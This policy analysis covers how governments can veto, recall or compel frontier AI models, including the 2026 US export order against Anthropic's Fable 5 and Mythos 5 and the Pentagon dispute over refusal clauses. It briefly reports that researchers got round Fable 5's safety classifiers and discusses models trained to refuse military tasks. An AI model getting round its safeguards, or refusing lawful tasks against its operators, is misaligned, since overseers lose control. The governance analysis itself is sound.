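OpenAI's own idea is much weaker. Sam Altman suggested that it and other leading developers each give the government a 5 per cent stake, which would need approval from Congress, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Altman's proposals do not include the board positions Sanders wants (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*). The government already holds nearly 10 per cent of Intel without a board seat (Thubron, 2026, *US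 government could take a stake in OpenAI*).

Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that administration officials disagreed about where the money should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to seed Trump Accounts, savings accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Neither proposal, as reported, includes a veto. The R Street Institute, which opposes all such stakes, worries that officials would use them to press companies over what their models tell people. That is possible, but it would be informal pressure, which officials can apply without owning shares.

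### Conditions on a foreign purchase

CFIUS can impose detailed conditions on a foreign purchase without taking a stake in the company. The most ambitious example is the agreement it negotiated with TikTok. A draft from the summer of 2022, about 100 pages long with comments from lawyers on both sides, leaked a year later. Gizmodo could not independently verify the draft, and TikTok responded by describing its work to isolate American users' data.

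The draft would have given the Justice and Defense departments an unusual degree of control over TikTok's American business. ETCentric's *Plans for TikTok Containment Would Give Feds Broad Power* lists the main powers. Officials could have inspected facilities, records and servers with little or no notice. They could have blocked changes to the app's terms of service, moderation rules and privacy policy, and vetoed the executives who led its US data security organisation. In some circumstances they could have made ByteDance temporarily shut down the app in the United States.

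The company would also have had to accept a source code inspector, a cybersecurity auditor and an outside monitor. Inspection rights and outside monitors are fairly typical of CFIUS agreements, but Ama Adams (2023), a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said she had never seen language that went so far in setting up a structure with allegiance to the United States.

A similar agreement could give officials strong control over the release of an AI model and who gets access to it. They could refuse a change to the rules on what customers may ask for, or take the service offline. They could not control training or internal research unless the agreement named them. Representatives Mike Rogers and Michael McCaul saw a comparable gap in TikTok's case. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Rogers, Mccaul Demand Answers from Admin on Tiktok Cfius Security Concerns*, they focused on control of TikTok's core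 technology, "most importantly its algorithm".

The government never signed the agreement, and in 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. The government later argued in court that it could not reliably check whether ByteDance was complying, because TikTok's source code ran to about 2 billion lines and Oracle, TikTok's partner, had estimated that a review would take three years. Compliance would be even harder to check at an AI developer, since reading a model's weights does not tell an inspector what the model will do.

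CFIUS does enforce its security agreements. It fined T-Mobile, whose main shareholder is Deutsche Telekom, $60 million for breaching one through unauthorised access to sensitive data. But CFIUS can make demands only when there is a foreign buyer or investor. It would have no authority over a developer funded entirely by Americans, though it might if the developer sold a foreign fund a board seat or access to technical information.

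Italy has a broader rule. Under its "golden power" law of 2012, companies with strategic assets must notify the government of foreign purchases and of some of their own decisions, including mergers and moving their headquarters abroad. The government normally has 45 days to refuse or set conditions, and silence counts as approval. An unauthorised decision is void, and the company can be fined up to twice the value of the deal.

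In June 2023 the government used this law on Pirelli, a tyre maker whose largest shareholder was the Chinese state company Sinochem, with 37 per cent. Ministers were concerned about sensors in Pirelli's tyres that collect data on vehicles and roads. They barred Sinochem from directing Pirelli's management and restricted the information it could receive. They also gave Camfin, the holding company of Pirelli's long-time leader Marco Tronchetti Provera, the sole right to choose Pirelli's chief executive, and required a four-fifths majority of the board for certain strategic decisions.

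Pirelli's board had 15 members, so any four directors could block those decisions. The government had in effect given the veto to a private shareholder it trusted, who understood tyres and already attended the meetings. This approach is attractive for AI because officials lack expertise. It would protect a developer's technology and leadership from a foreign owner, but it would not restrain the trusted managers if they wanted to start a reckless training run.

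### Secret notices in Britain

British ministers have some powers over communications companies that do not depend on a company being sold or on the government owning a share in it. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows them to serve two kinds of notice, each with a judicial commissioner's approval. A national security notice orders a telecommunications operator to take steps the minister considers necessary for national security, such as providing services to help an intelligence agency. A technical capability notice requires an operator to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants, which can include the ability to remove encryption the operator itself applied. The recipient of either notice may not reveal its existence without permission.

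A 2024 amendment brought the system closer to a consent right. Ministers can now require an operator to tell them, a reasonable time in advance, about planned changes that would reduce its ability to assist with surveillance. This duty alone does not let ministers block a product, as the Home Office maintained, but once they hear of a change they can serve a technical capability notice. An operator that asks for a review of the notice must not reduce its existing capability while the review continues. Together, these rules can delay a launch for months.

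The dispute with Apple made this secret system partly public. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users abroad. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, its strongest encryption for backups, to new users in Britain. The company also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which rejected the government's attempt to keep even the bare details of the case secret.

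In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that ministers had served a new notice covering only British users. The government will not confirm or deny individual notices, so the public account comes from press reports, Apple's limited statements and what the tribunal has released.

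Apple's response shows how a company can frustrate an order to do technical work. It withdrew the feature from British users without publicly agreeing to build a way into it. Those users lost protection, which may have been much of what ministers wanted, but there is no public sign that the government got the worldwide access the original order demanded.

The Act defines a telecommunications operator so broadly that a chatbot provider with British users probably counts as one. Ministers could then require the provider to give advance notice of a plan to encrypt conversations so that it could no longer read them. A national security notice might even oblige the provider to give an intelligence agency access to a model. But the 2024 duty would not require the provider to announce a training run or the internal use of a model for AI research, because neither weakens anyone's ability to carry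 out a warrant.

### A consent list for a frontier developer

None of these arrangements covers the main decisions of an AI developer, but a government could combine their methods in a single list. In plain words, it might require consent before the company:

1. starts a training run that it expects to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations;
2. uses a new model to design, train or test other AI models;
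3. offers a new model to anyone outside the company;
4. transfers a copy of a model's weights to another organisation or another country;
5. lets anyone acquire the power to decide important matters in the company.

The company would give the government 30 days' notice, and the government's silence would count as approval. A company that breached the rules would face a large fine and lose access to rented computing power. But a developer could comply with every word of the list and still do much of what the government wanted to prevent.

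Suppose officials approve a 29-day training run on 100,000 chips. On day 12, a test shows that the partly trained model can break into well-defended computer networks. The company already has consent for the run, and it has not yet used the model for research, released it or moved its weights, any of which would require consent again. It can therefore continue training for the remaining 17 days, and the government has no veto.

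The drafters could require the company to stop and seek consent again when a dangerous capability appears, but a new 30-day review would last longer than the whole training run. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the idle cluster would waste $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over the 30 days. The company would have a strong financial reason not to test its half-trained models too carefully. A better rule would require tests at fixed points, pause the run when the model crosses a listed threshold, and give officials perhaps three days to respond. Even this rule would miss a capability that nobody had thought to list or that the tests could not detect.

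A company could avoid the computing threshold by splitting its training into separate runs. It could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then improve it with another 3 × 10^25. Each run is below the limit of 10^26, but together they exceed it. The rule therefore has to count all the computing power that went into a model, including its earlier versions. The threshold would also need regular revision. If better methods halved the computing power required each year, then in two years a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with a quarter as many.

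Internal use is harder to define. A broad reading of the second item would cover an engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in training code, so officials would receive notices about routine work. If the drafters limited the item to research that a model carries out alone, the company could get around the limit by having an employee approve each step without reading it. The drafters might do better to require consent for specific permissions, such as letting agents start training runs or change their own limits, because the company's computer systems can record and enforce those.

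The release item would cover a public launch and probably a limited preview, but it could miss a later change that matters more. A developer might release a cautious model with consent, then remove a safeguard or connect the model to new tools a month later. The company would say that this is the same model, and under the wording above it would be right. The drafters would have to require consent for material changes to a model's safeguards, tools or permitted users as well.

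A consent requirement for transfers of model weights would be hard to apply because developers constantly copy weights between data centres. If every copy to a rented server counted as a transfer, the government would have to approve routine maintenance. It could exempt approved cloud companies, but would then need to consider their security too. A partner can also gain some of a model's abilities without receiving its weights, by sending the model millions of questions and training its own system on the answers, a method called distillation. British investment screening can cover the sale of individual assets, so it might cover a sale of weights, but it would not obviously cover distillation.

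The change-of-control item would stop a rival from buying the company without approval, but not necessarily from hiring away its staff. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of the AI start-up Inflection, including two of its founders, without buying the company. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. The drafters could also require government consent for large licensing deals, but they could not prevent researchers from leaving.

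## Orders that block a model's release or export

A government without a standing veto can still order a company to hold back a model, or to withdraw one that customers are already using. It needs a law that applies to the model, but not the company's prior agreement. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic such an order, three days after the company launched its newest models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time Washington had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials relied on export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technical knowledge away from foreign rivals.

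### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of approved organisations for defensive use. The company released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block apparent hacking attempts (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

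Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way round some of those safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

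The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. If Anthropic's side is right about the deadline, it ran out almost three hours before the company received anything in writing.

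The written order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before sending either model to "any destination worldwide" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026) or giving it to a foreign national anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

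A US official told Axios that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising the letter would force the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics, and understood the real concern to be the weakness Amazon had found. Suspected Chinese access may have been another concern. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having already used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan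 also relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. These worries would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which lacks most of Fable 5's safeguards and so is little affected by a way round them.

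The government and Anthropic still disagree about how serious the weakness was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the weakness made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox that the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and reported that they could find the same software flaws.

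Anthropic's tests are decent evidence that the Amazon report described nothing new. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the report, agreed, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The tests are weaker evidence that nobody could have taken the method further. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He did not describe that evaluation in enough detail to compare it with Anthropic's tests.

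### How a ban on foreigners became a worldwide recall

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells that company alone that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement applies immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

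Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

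The order applied inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Releasing it to a French engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa therefore counts as an export to France. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

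Anthropic could therefore serve only citizens and permanent residents who were in the United States, and it had no reliable way to identify them. A customer's internet address gives a rough location but not a nationality. Many customers also use Fable 5 through another company's product, so Anthropic sees that company's requests but knows nothing about the people behind them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the controls could also cover automated agents and internal tools that pass a foreign employee's work to the model.

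Even a good nationality check would have been risky. If 5 million foreign nationals had tried to use the model and the check had wrongly admitted one in a thousand, Anthropic would have made 5,000 unlicensed exports. Under the 2018 Act, a person who wilfully breaks export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, which may explain why the company shut down the service within five hours.

The order's immediate start mattered as much as its rule on nationality. Banks verify their customers' identities, and an AI developer could learn to do the same in a few months. If Lutnick had given Anthropic 60 days to comply, the company might have kept a smaller service running for verified Americans.

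### Whether using a model is an export

BIS had never treated a model this way. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things the government might be controlling. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself, but they stay on the servers when a customer uses the model. Particular answers might count if they contain information needed to develop or use something already controlled, such as equipment for cyberattacks. It is hardest to argue that any use of the model is an export, which is the reading Lutnick's order depended on.

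BIS's earlier advice contradicts it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that letting customers use software remotely was a service, not an export, unless the provider also transferred technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown points out that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

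The government's best reply is probably that a foreign rival gains some of a model's abilities by training its own system on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. But the Harvard essay notes that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed export rule, even though an expert can, with a lot of work, recover the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly than object code.

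Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before the letter was public. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". No court decided the matter. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the models became available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

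The procedure also drew complaints from both parties. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had consulted and given public notice as the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what evidence he had and whether he had judged other developers' models by the same standard. Kessler later said that BIS had held no interagency review and did not need one. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter does not require their approval. The "is informed" letter thus gave a single department the power to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people, ten days after Executive Order 14409 had ruled out mandatory licensing.

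### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency found its changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic describes the same work as cooperation and says CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since an agency may consider a safeguard very strong and still want a particular gap closed.

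On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations on a list attached to his letter, including their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained off limits. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For those few days, the Commerce Department in effect chose Anthropic's customers for its most powerful model.

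Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

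Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. It promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to assign staff to help with those tests and to set aside a significant amount of computing power for government research. Anthropic has trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. Some users complained that the restored Fable 5 was worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

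Unlike most vetoes, this one made a company act, because the product was already on sale. Anthropic was losing customers every day the product was offline, and it had filed confidentially to go public. Lutnick's first letter did not ask for early access or computing power. Anthropic had been giving the government models to test for almost two years, so some of these promises extended what it already did, but it now makes them under an explicit threat that the controls could return. Kessler told Congress that other developers know BIS has "tools at our disposal". By then, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

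### What cloud companies can report and cut off

Anthropic sells its models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These cloud companies run the models on their own machines, handle customers' accounts and often do their own tests, one of which started the Fable 5 case.

Amazon had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to harm it. It has invested at least $13 billion in the company and earns money from hosting it, but it also develops competing models. Amazon would not discuss what it told officials, saying only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks. Whatever Jassy intended, a developer must now expect that its host may report a problem to the government before the two companies have agreed how serious it is.

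A cloud company can count the chips a developer rents, but it may know little about what the chips are computing, particularly if the customer encrypts its data. It would therefore find it easier to detect the start of a large training run than to tell whether a model had become dangerous. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

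Cloud companies can also cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021 Amazon Web Services gave the social network Parler little more than a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, and Parler stayed offline for about five weeks. Amazon made that decision itself, under its terms of service. A government could informally press a cloud company to do the same, or send the company its own "is informed" letter.

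Export law gives cloud companies that host a model a reason to comply with an order addressed to someone else. The regulations forbid anyone to store, transport or otherwise service an item while knowing that its export breaks the rules. If access to Fable 5 counted as an export, a company that knowingly kept serving it to foreigners would have broken the law along with Anthropic.

A government could cut off computing power to influence decisions that Lutnick's order did not cover, such as those about training and internal research. But several cloud companies supply Anthropic, so officials would have to approach all of them, and the cutoff would also shut down harmless products that run on the same machines. This method works much less well against Google or xAI, which own large data centres and would receive the order themselves.

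### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission gained a comparable power on 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with those rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that ignores such a request.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how the models work and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks (dangers serious enough to affect the whole EU market), protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk when its evaluation raises a "serious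 and substantiated concern". Article 93 requires only that withdrawing a model be necessary and appropriate, which leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion.

A case would usually start with a demand for documents or a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission's AI Office can then evaluate the model through its normal interface or source code, and may appoint outside experts to help. It can also hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding. Before ordering a measure, the Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can skip this step, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the decision.

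Anthropic had less than a day, whereas even a fast European case would probably take weeks because the evaluation comes first. The Commission would also have to give reasons for its decision, which would have addressed Anthropic's main complaint about Lutnick's letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The European procedure is closer to that standard, though a company facing a vague finding of systemic risk might not consider it clear.

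The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. Because the company pays the fine, a rich developer might weigh it against the profits from staying on the market. Executives are less likely to do so if they could go to prison.

The Commission's order would also be easier to obey without a global shutdown. It applies to the EU market, so the developer could block customers in the member states and keep selling elsewhere, as companies already do with some products. Lutnick's order applied to people based on their nationality, which a developer cannot determine from a user's location.

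### What such orders leave untouched

Both kinds of order mainly control distribution. Lutnick's letter named two models and did not stop Anthropic from training their successor. American citizens and permanent residents on its staff could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5 for research. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

The deemed export rule is on its firmest legal ground when foreign employees handle the weights themselves. A government could therefore disrupt a developer's research by barring those employees, because many of the best researchers at American companies come from abroad. But the ban would depend on people's nationality, while the danger lies in particular projects. Rozenshtein adds that such a ban might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that prompted it.

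Neither Washington nor Brussels can recall published weights, so an order to the developer only stops that developer from distributing new copies. American export regulations also generally exclude software published for anyone to use, so a developer that releases its weights openly may put them outside the law Lutnick used. Anthropic said the models that could reproduce Amazon's findings included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes its weights.

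An order can also push customers towards such alternatives. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) sums up the message to them as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI", and some European politicians called Washington's power a "kill switch". Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects that term in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order wasn't aimed at Europe. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital or bank that lost the service would have had the same problem whatever Lutnick intended.

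It is unclear how many customers left. The models were back in under three weeks, and Anthropic's older ones had stayed available, so most users could wait. A longer ban might have driven more of them away. It would also have kept Mythos 5 from the foreign companies that were using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, while criminals went on using whatever models they could get.

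## Powers to compel an AI company to work for the state

An order like the one against Fable 5 can keep a model off the market, but a government needs a power to compel supply if its military wants to use a model on terms the developer refuses. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, during the Korean War. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, then punished the company under different laws.

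### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act began with seven titles. Four lapsed in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. One of those four had let the government requisition private property. The three remaining titles all leave a company with its owners.

Title I of the US Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it before its other orders. Officials do this by placing a rated order, which is an ordinary purchase order with a code that marks its priority. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of them a year, mostly for routine military supplies. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Before he controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that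 it is scarce and critical, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise seriously disrupt that market.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for an AI developer, but a prison term would be serious for its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government make or guarantee loans, promise to buy a product in advance or install equipment in a private factory. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes one use of these powers, to support American oil production and refining. A company can refuse this support, so Title III gives the government influence over an AI developer only if the developer wants something, such as help with a data centre. Grabow (2026), in *The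 Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence.

Title VII lets officials demand records and sworn testimony and inspect premises, with the same maximum penalties as Title I. If obeying a rated order makes a company late with another customer's delivery, that customer cannot recover damages for the delay, but the title does not compensate the company for its own losses. Title VII is also the legal basis for CFIUS and for voluntary agreements between competing companies. The Trump administration turned to such agreements in June 2026 to increase munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

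Most of these powers are temporary. Congress had extended them through September 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, which reprints part of an analysis by Rozenshtein. Whether Congress has renewed them since, and on what terms, is unconfirmed. If it has not, the government has lost priority orders, allocation, Title III incentives and the power to demand information. Voluntary agreements, CFIUS and the protection from damages claims are permanent.

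The Pentagon could still fall back on a provision of the Military Selective Service Act, which lets the president place compulsory orders for "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take possession of a company's plant if it refuses. Congress wrote the provision for factories, and it is a poor fit for an AI model that runs on a cloud company's servers.

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden was the first to apply the Defense Production Act to AI developers. Section 4.2 of his October 2023 executive order used Title VII to make them report their training plans, safety test results, and who held a model's weights and how they protected them. The order covered models above a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 11.6 days at full speed to reach the model threshold,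 so officials would have known about it before anyone used it for a reportable run.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the underlying executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

Rozenshtein thinks this precedent supports both the government and developers. After 2023, a developer can hardly argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. But Biden only asked companies for information, and Rozenshtein calls a move from Title VII to Title I "an enormous escalation".

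### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between the company and the government, and separates undisputed facts from each side's arguments.

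Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial one. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But its rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do,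 and that a supplier should not add its own limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the clause in every AI contract.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

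Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He said he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

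The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". OpenAI had already announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon.

### Two laws, two courts and opposite results

A supply-chain risk designation excludes a supplier from certain defence procurement on the grounds that it endangers national security. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

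| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Much the same, but also to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
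| Early ruling | Judge suspended the measures on 26 March | Court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Permanent injunction in force | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In April the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during the US war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The harm to Anthropic may not have been small. More than a hundred business customers had told the company they were worried about the measures, and Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

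In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in the California case that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo in which officials complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern that the company was a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Lin also found that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct and did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

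The memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence was against this. Once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic cannot read its prompts, alter it or shut it down, and the government eventually backed away from its claim of a back door.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority focused instead on how Anthropic trains a model before delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a developer "manipulates" its product if it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The developer's motive is irrelevant to this test, and the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas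 thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". He rejected the free speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Both courts can be right about the technology. Anthropic has no control over a model already on a classified network, but it decides how to train the next one. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it, which gives the Pentagon some protection. Testing would probably catch a model that refuses a whole category of missions, but it might miss one that refuses only in rare circumstances.

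The legal disagreement is harder to reconcile. The majority said the California case involved a different statute, and that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions there. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority relied on the word "manipulate", which does not always imply a bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court used a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words described different threats. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and warned that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the label.

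Her objection is persuasive. Developers train all the leading commercial models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could treat almost any of them as a risk. The military has a legitimate interest in knowing whether a model will refuse a lawful order, but it can protect that interest by buying a different model, which Lin agreed it was free to do.

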